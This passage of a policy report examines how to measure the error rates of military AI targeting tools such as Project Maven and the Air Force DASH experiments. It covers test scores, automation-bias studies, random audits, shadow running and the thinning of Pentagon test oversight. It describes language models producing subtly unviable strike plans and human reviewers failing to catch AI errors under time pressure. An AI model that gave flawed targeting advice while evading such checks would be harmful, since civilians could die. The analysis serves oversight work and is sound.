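The open-source information may matter most, because a public map or a school's website is independent of the database that produced the target. Checking the target against that same database would not catch the database's mistakes. But Maven cannot correct the official databases, so a false record that it flags may reappear in the next target list unless a person changes it.

More warnings will help only if staff act on them, and officials reportedly ignored the warnings they already had. False alarms could make staff even less likely to act. If, for example, 10 of 1,000 targets are civilian, and the new check flags nine of them but also 10% of the other 990, analysts will get 108 warnings, of which only nine are correct. Staff who find that eleven of every twelve warnings are false may start to skip them when they are in a hurry.

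No error rates for the new checks are public. A fall in reported civilian deaths would be weak evidence that they work, because Central Command changed the software, the sources and the human procedures at the same time. Maven's record from the first days of the war also comes from a version that Central Command no longer uses.

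## What can tests and exercises show that combat cannot?

Central Command could measure how well Maven's new checks work without waiting for another strike. It could give the staff records for 1,000 buildings whose real use it already knows, include some outdated records, and count how many of those the staff catch. Nobody could run this test in combat, because no commander would knowingly put a school on a real target list.

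The organisers of a test know the right answers, so they can count the targets that the software missed and the nominations that officers rejected. They can also run similar cases with and without the software, a comparison that war records usually lack. But tests are less realistic than combat, because no real enemy is trying to defeat the software, nobody dies if an answer is wrong, and the only difficulties are those the designers thought of. The Excalibur shell was 97% reliable in an operational test, but its hit rate in Ukraine collapsed under Russian jamming.

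### Maven's test scores

The best-known test scores for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to a summary in The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, attributes the 84% to analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps and adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, which would help explain the lower score in snow.

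The summaries differ on whether the 60% applies to tanks or to objects in general, and neither gives the number of images or the rate of false positives. If the figure is the share of tanks that the software recognised, it is recall, and a program that called every vehicle a tank would score 100%.

The comparison also leaves out speed. If the software can search ten times as many images as an analyst in the same time, it will find about seven times as many tanks, even though it finds only 60% of the tanks in those images and the analyst finds 84%. It may also produce far more false alarms, but there is no published figure for how many.

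Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began in 2017. That score is higher than the one from 2024, but it doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the objects, the images and probably the measure were different.

Schuyler Moore, Central Command's technology chief, said in November 2023 that AI's "performance is still quite up and down", according to Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023). Her remark is consistent with scores that halve in snow, but it was a general judgement about AI, not a measurement of Maven.

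All these figures are out of date. The military has since added language models and changed Maven repeatedly, and no comparable scores for the newer versions appear to be public.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more about software that helps plan attacks. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams spent about two weeks building AI tools for air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. The battle managers tried the tools in simulated combat.

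| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible and permissible | Decisions seven times as fast | Software errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Recommendations 16 times as fast | Software errors similar to human errors |
| DASH 3, autumn | Draw up a plan of action | Up to 90% faster | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |

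*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment. Battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar but not identical one with the new software. They had therefore already had some practice when they began the second run. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times as fast, but it could easily have hidden a small rise in errors caused by the software. Starting half the crews with the software would have removed this problem.

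In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people.

Major General Robert Claude (no connection with the language model) sounded less impressed. He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes for three, but its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors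 are harder for people to catch than absurd ones.

Both descriptions of DASH 2 could be accurate, since some of the human plans weren't viable either. If 70% of plans are good whoever writes them, about one of three human plans will be bad, as will about three of ten from the software. The staff then have more bad plans to weed out, even though the error rate is the same. One company's tool scored about 70%, and Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said that fixing one algorithm would have raised its score above 90%.

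Even the gain in speed depends on the measure used. Ohlund put it at sixteen-fold. Claude's times imply that the software produced a set of plans 120 times as fast, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain in plans per minute.

The DASH 3 results were much more favourable to the software. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes.

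That gap is too large to dismiss, but Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the battle managers under stress and given them unfamiliar problems outside their normal jobs, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. Most of them knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile data, and some forgot details under pressure. By contrast, the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data so that its software could read them.

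Picking the highest-scoring of several tools also tends to overstate how good that tool is. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80%, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the luckiest would typically score about 90%. This effect could not raise a score from 48% to 97%, but it could make a good tool look excellent. The other tools' scores would show how much luck was involved, but the Air Force has not published them.

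It is also doubtful whether DASH 3 tested the fault Claude described. Henley writes that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could respond well to such an announcement and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, although its own software developers had entered a team. The published accounts do not mention any outside judge or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Hiding this would have been an easy safeguard against bias, since an officer's expectations of AI, high or low, may affect how they judge a plan.

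Later experiments have produced less information about quality. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools so that one identified objects, the next matched them with weapons or other resources, and the last wrote plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Errors matter more in such a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH in which software compared, in real time, how crews performed with and without the tools, but it reports no accuracy figures.

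DASH 2 and DASH 3 measured how well people and software plan, but not whether they can recognise a target. DASH 2 began with an already identified target. A plan to bomb the school in Minab could have scored as viable and tactically valid if the scenario had listed the building as a naval facility.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters can also measure automation bias directly by giving people wrong advice on purpose. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of these ten rounds, after giving an answer, they saw a recommendation that they were told came from either an AI or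 a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by arguing that people who know a little about AI are confident in it, while people who know more are also aware of its limits.

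Switching is not always a mistake, however, since the advice may be right. The participants also found the task hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) in practice, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, so the study is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the others.

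These percentages make both groups look more resistant than they were. Each cadet had five easier rounds, each with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, so about 524 rounds in all should have included advice. The published percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they appear to include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The study's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, so the cadets still did much better.

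Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45% of rounds, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. But the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If the AI was right about half the time, 44% of all rounds would mean cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe unless most of them already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

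It is unclear why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. Their training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against the public's 52%, but they still followed bad advice less often after adjusting for this. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and AI was much more familiar by then.

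Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but it means a label such as "proven in combat" could itself make officers check less.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence for it was weaker when experts did tasks like those in their jobs, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check the AI's answers. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), experimenters cut an AI's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and people still tended to agree with it when it was wrong. More information about the situation reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

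None of these experiments reproduces the pressures of a headquarters at war. Fear of killing the wrong person might make an officer more careful than a cadet looking at a picture of an aeroplane, but weeks of fatigue and demands for more targets could make the officer less careful.

### Scoring the person and the machine

Testers need to score the software alone, the staff alone, and the two together, because the first two scores don't determine the third. For example, if the soldiers' 84% and Maven's 60% come from the same images, the soldiers missed 16% of the tanks and the software missed 40%, but testers can't tell from those figures how many the two would miss together.

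| How the soldiers work | Share of tanks found |
|---|---|
| They search every image and also accept the software's correct detections | 84% to 100% |
| They look only at what the software has flagged | 44% to 60% |

The exact figure depends on whether the soldiers and the software miss the same tanks. If soldiers are so short of time that they look only at flagged images, software that could have helped them will instead make them miss more tanks, at least among the images they would have had time to search without it.

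The same holds for false positives. Say the software wrongly flags 40 of 400 farm trucks, and an officer working alone would also get 40 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only about four trucks, so the officer's review will prevent most of the errors. If the same feature misleads both, such as pipes on the back of a truck, the review may prevent none. It will also prevent none if the officer has stopped checking.

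Separate scores show what needs fixing. If the software was wrong and the officer agreed, better software or more careful review could have prevented the error. But sometimes the software is right and people overrule it, and more scepticism towards it would not prevent that error. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

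The published DASH results on quality compare the software's plans with people's. They don't show what share of the plans crews chose with the software's help were good, although those are the plans a commander would carry out in war.

The combined score also depends on pace. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. That is one target every 17 seconds, though many people share the work. Testers could give officers the same nominations under three time limits: ten minutes, one minute, and 20 seconds for each nomination. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds. The results would show how many more errors officers make when they have less time.

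### Combining test and combat evidence

Tests and combat records can complement each other. Testers can measure how often the software errs in snow, but they don't know how much of the next war will be fought in snow. Combat records contain the weather, terrain and sensor for each target nomination, even when nobody learns whether the nomination was correct.

If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the shares of targets that the software finds in each condition in a test, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the shares of targets that appear in those conditions in combat, then the expected recall is

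*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

If Maven's 60% is its score on clear ground and 30% is its score in snow, a test with a tenth of the tanks in snow would give an overall score of 57%. In a winter campaign with seven-tenths of the tanks in snow, the expected score would be 39%, although the software is no worse than before. The army can only estimate the share of tanks in snow during a campaign, because it doesn't know where all the enemy's tanks are.

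Estimating precision in combat also requires the base rate of targets in the field. Testers often include many targets because recall is hard to measure with only a few, so precision in a test will usually be higher than on a road full of civilian traffic.

Sometimes a war brings conditions that were not tested. If a fifth of the tanks in the winter campaign are in thick smoke, and the software was never tested in smoke, it might find all of those tanks or none of them. Its overall recall could then be anywhere from 31% to 51%. That range is wide, but it gives the testers a reason to test in smoke next.

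Combat can also show that a test was wrong. Suppose the army captures some ground and finds 200 tanks that its drones had filmed. The software had detected 50 of them, or 25%, compared with the 39% expected from the test results. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, unless many of the tanks were parked together under the same camouflage. Investigators might then discover that the missed tanks had white nets over them. Once testers add pictures of such nets to the test, they can measure the effect precisely and check whether a new version of the software overcomes it. They could do the same for the Russian trucks with zebra stripes.

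Officers' behaviour in exercises should also be compared with their behaviour in war. If they reject 15% of nominations in an exercise but only 2% in war, they may be checking less carefully in war. The software may also have produced better nominations there. To distinguish these explanations, testers would have to give the officers nominations with known errors at the wartime pace.

A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the Pentagon lacks the analytical tools to assure AI's accuracy in the field and has made only limited efforts to identify errors systematically. Testing language models is also harder than testing older software. War on the Rocks notes that generative models change constantly, which makes a single test before deployment obsolete.

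Testers can partly address this by running each new version on the same set of cases, kept hidden from the developers so nobody can tune the software to pass. But they can link the test results to results in combat only if wartime records include which version produced each target nomination.

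## How could better evidence be gathered during a war?

Many gaps in combat records exist because nobody saved the relevant facts or made the necessary checks at the time. An armed force could fill some of these gaps during the war, and the easiest way to start is to keep better records.

### Records of every nomination

A useful log would include every nomination, even those officers rejected. For each one, it would list the data used, the software version, the confidence score, any warnings on the screen, and the reviewer's decision and reason. The software would have to save all this at the time, before anyone knew how the strike turned out.

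Such a log supplies the denominator that strike records lack. It can't show which rejected nominations were real targets, but it can help analysts narrow the search for the software's mistakes. If officers rejected 400 nominations, 250 of them because civilians were nearby or no aircraft was free, the mistakes are more likely to be among the 150 rejected because officers doubted the target. The software passes over far more objects than it nominates, so the log could keep a random sample of the passed-over objects for estimating recall.

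The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems, already requires testers to record how an AI component's inputs and outputs change between versions of the data and the model.

Storing the log would cost little, but filling it in would take a lot of officers' time. If officers spent ten seconds picking a reason from a list for each nomination, 5,000 nominations a day, the pace Katrina Manson reported for Maven, would take about 14 hours of staff time a day. Hurried officers might also click whichever reason comes first. Commanders could object that enemy spies would want the log, and reviewers could object that it might be used against them in an investigation. But it would also protect a reviewer who raised a doubt that others ignored.

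### Shadow running

In shadow running, a system makes recommendations that analysts score later but the staff never see. A headquarters could test a new version this way while its staff kept using the old one.

Shadow running keeps the software from influencing the people it is compared with. It also provides evidence that strike records lack, about targets that the software would attack and people would not. For example, if the staff nominate 200 targets in one month and the shadow system nominates 300, with 150 on both lists, the system has nominated 150 targets that the staff did not.

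| | Real targets | Not targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Not checked | Not checked | 150 |
| Software only | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Staff only | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Analysts can skip the 150 nominations that the software and the staff share, because these add the same number of real targets and false nominations to each side's total. The software found 20 more real targets than the staff and made 80 more false nominations.

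A house nominated as a target is easier to investigate if nobody has bombed it, because a drone can watch it for a week. Analysts still have to work out what it was being used for on the day it was nominated, because a rocket crew may have left since then. Officers never see the system's recommendations during shadow running, so it can't show whether they would have accepted the bad ones.

Commanders have good reason to object that the shadow system may spot a rocket launcher that the staff miss, and that the launcher may then kill their soldiers. A short trial limits that risk. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) sets a goal of being able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release. A two-week shadow trial could fit into that period. At 1,000 nominations a day, it would produce 14,000 recommendations, far more than analysts could check.

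### Random audits

In a random audit, a computer picks some of the nominations, and independent analysts investigate them. Vetting helps to prevent mistakes, but it can't give an overall error rate because staff choose doubtful targets for it. Random selection removes this verification bias, provided the auditors reach a finding on every case.

The auditors should not know whether the software nominated an object, because that may sway them. They could guess if they received only nominated objects, so the computer should mix in objects that the software passed over. They also need their own sources, because an auditor who checked the Minab school against the official database and seven-year-old images would probably have approved it as a target.

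By the rule of three, an audit that finds no errors needs about 300 random checks to support a claimed error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 for one below 0.1%. The size of the campaign hardly matters, so 300 random checks are almost as informative about 100,000 nominations as about 10,000. But planning for no errors is optimistic, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of passing 300 checks without one. Each error that auditors find raises the number of checks they need.

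| Errors found | Checks needed to support a rate below 1% | Checks needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

These figures are for one overall rate. A commander may also want the rate for each type of target, which requires a different audit plan. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 nominations, and auditors check 300 picked at random from the whole list.

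| Target type | Nominations | Likely number in a sample of 300 | Highest plausible error rate if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 7,000 | 210 | 1.4% |
| Buildings | 2,800 | 84 | 3.5% |
| Individual people | 200 | 6 | 39% |

Auditors would learn almost nothing from the sample about people, the targets for whom a mistake may be hardest to spot. A better plan would be to check 300 vehicles, 300 buildings and all 200 people. Suppose the auditors find errors in 1% of the vehicles, 5% of the buildings and 20% of the people. That makes 58 errors in 800 checks, or 7%, but this overstates the campaign's error rate because the auditors checked a larger share of the buildings and people, where errors were more common. Applying each rate to all the nominations of that type gives 70 errors for vehicles, 140 for buildings and 40 for people, or 250 in 10,000 nominations (2.5%).

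Auditing 1% of 5,000 daily nominations would mean 50 checks a day. At two hours each, the checks would need about 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts. They would complete 300 checks in six days and 3,000 in two months, by which time the military might have replaced the model. Commanders short of analysts could fairly object that these 13 would prevent more harm by vetting doubtful targets.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject one valid target in 100, 3,000 checks of valid targets will produce about 30 apparent errors even if the software made none. A second team would have to re-examine those cases to support a claimed error rate of 0.1%. If an auditor finds a real mistake before the strike, the staff must call off the strike, but they should still log the mistake as a software error.

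### Evidence from outside

Auditors inside a headquarters may share its blind spots, which outside evidence can reveal. The best outside evidence comes from visiting the strike site, as Khan and Gopal did in Iraq, but investigators need safe access before witnesses leave and people clear the rubble.

Hospital records can give the date and nature of injuries, but they miss people who die under a collapsed building. Mortality surveys include those people but usually can't link each death to a particular strike. Casualty monitors such as Airwars can make that link, but only for strikes that somebody reports.

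None of these sources shows which strikes began with software. The military could solve that problem by giving investigators a list of randomly chosen strike locations, some nominated by software and some by people, without telling them which were which. The investigators' findings would then be independent of the software's output.

Comparing two incomplete searches can also show how many cases both missed. Suppose that monitors find 40 mistaken strikes, a military inquiry finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The monitors found 12 of the inquiry's 30, or 40%. If they found the same share of all mistaken strikes, their 40 cases are 40% of a total of 100. The two lists together contain 58, so 42 are on neither list. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If the deadliest strikes tend to appear on both lists, the true total is higher.

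Armed forces often reply that outsiders lack the information to judge a strike, as General Townsend did in the war against Islamic State. That objection is much weaker if the military supplies the locations. Governments of countries under attack may also refuse access, as Iran did to the UN mission.

### Withholding a tool

None of these measures fully shows what would have happened without the software. Assigning the software at random would show this, but some units or targets would have to go without it.

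An army could draw lots to decide which units receive new AI software first. Nobody has shown whether these systems raise or lower the rate of mistaken strikes. If they raise it, civilians near a unit without the software are safer, and an army that never compares units with and without it may use a harmful tool for years. When trainers or licences are scarce, some units have to wait anyway. Drawing lots for the order takes little effort and stops commanders from always giving new software to their keenest unit.

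On the other hand, patients in a medical trial normally consent, while civilians near a target can't, and soldiers can hardly refuse. A commander with good reason to believe that a tool finds rocket launchers sooner has a duty to give it to the troops under fire. The law of war also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, so withholding software that is better at recognising schools could be unlawful.

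The second case is persuasive for a tool that troops already rely on, or one that counters an immediate threat. It is weak for a new tool that is in short supply and whose benefits are unproven. Even then, an independent board should review the results at set dates and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

Another design gives every officer the software's recommendation, but for a random half of nominations the officer first has to record a judgement without it. If officers rejected 15% of nominations when they judged first and 5% when they saw the recommendation first, then seeing it first would change about one decision in ten. Auditors would still have to find out whether those changes were for the better.

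### The American rules

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, further testing after changes, and monitoring for new conditions that call for more tests. It also requires the Pentagon's testing office to set standards for collecting data once a system is in use. These measures must "provide sufficient confidence" that a system works as expected. In an annotated copy published by the think tank CNAS (2023), autonomous weapons expert Paul Scharre noted that the earlier version used the stronger word "ensure".

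The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It does cover software within a weapon that cues or ranks targets for an operator, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes those functions. It probably doesn't cover the same software in a headquarters platform such as Maven. This leaves out much of the AI use that matters, because the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the military is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. Claude's reported role in targeting was in decision support.

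The 2024 testing manual, which covers AI-enabled software in general, comes closer to what is needed. It requires test data that developers never see and evaluation of people and software together. It also calls for monitoring after a system enters service. But it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because the Pentagon considered methods for testing it immature.

Congress may close the gap in the directive by extending the rules to AI that recommends targets or helps to plan strikes. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would do this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but thinks it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

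### The people to do it

The Pentagon's testing office, which Congress created in 1983 as an independent check on weapons, would be an obvious choice to oversee audits, but it has lost many of its civilian posts. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cut, but on either count the office lost about two-thirds or more of them. By January 2026 it was back up to 45.

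The number of programs it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173. Testers told GAO that they each had to cover more programs, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. According to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), testers also had no access to central test data for about two months.

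According to Hegseth's order, the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Removing duplicated work could be reasonable, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had still not submitted a required report on the effects of the cuts (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

The January 2026 AI memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid deployment and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Much of the directive and the manual is department policy, so the board could in principle waive it.

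The Pentagon's AI office also has a division for the responsible use of AI. Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of ten authorised posts for this work were filled in February 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department then reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each of the three staff members. The armed services are supposed to do most of the work, but three people can't check much of it.

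Wherever the auditors work, their careers should not depend on the commander whose results they check. Dyson thought that kind of dependence had kept Basil Dickins from telling Bomber Command what it didn't want to hear.

### Legal reviews and repeated assessment

Lawyers review weapons separately from testers, and they assess whether forces can use a system lawfully rather than how often it makes mistakes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs such a review.

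A review before adoption can also miss faults that appear only in use. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drone mistakes civilians for targets when it views a local clothing pattern from a certain angle. In the other, officers under pressure type urgent requests to a language model, which responds by favouring speed over accuracy and misidentifies targets.

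Both systems had these faults from the start, and only people's knowledge of them has changed. Rules that require a new review when the software or its setting changes would therefore not apply. The Patriot clock error was a real example, since it was in the software long before Israeli data revealed it.

Kwik proposes that every legal approval be provisional, and that armed forces keep collecting data as a system is used and revise the approval when they learn something new. This can't prevent the first accident, but it may prevent later ones. Kwik concedes that existing law doesn't clearly require this and that it would burden poorer states. A formal review would also probably take longer than the month in which the hypothetical accidents happen. In the meantime, units would have to use drones and other sensors to watch what their own strikes do to civilians, and drones doing this can't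 look for new targets at the same time.

### Secrecy and speed

Armies have good reason to keep some test results secret. If an army announced that its software misses tanks under white nets, the enemy would cover its tanks with them. But an army can measure its software's errors without publishing the details. Auditors with security clearance can work on secret data, as GAO did when it examined the F-117's record.

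If only insiders see the results, though, bad ones are easy to hide. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the testing office removed all its public reports from its website. The two members of Congress point out that when one of these reports is classified, the law also requires an unclassified version. For targeting software, the military could wait some months, then publish the number of nominations audited and the share found wrong, leaving out the conditions in which the software fails.

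The need for speed is a good reason to skip some checks but not others. A strike on a launcher that is about to fire can't be held for two hours until an auditor reviews it, but a strike on a building usually can. Logs, shadow running and audits after a strike cause hardly any delay, though they take up analysts' time. The memorandum asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but nobody can tell whether that is true of a targeting system without measuring its error rate.

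The memorandum orders the AI office to measure how much each system is used and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those measures. They could include the share of target nominations that were wrong, but the memorandum doesn't require it. Without that figure, software that quickly produced many bad targets could receive more funding than slower software that produced fewer.

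Measuring errors could save time. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Officers have limited time to check targets, and without error rates they must guess which ones need the most attention. If audits found errors in 1% of vehicle targets and 20% of targets that were individual people, officers could approve vehicles faster and use the time saved to check the people.
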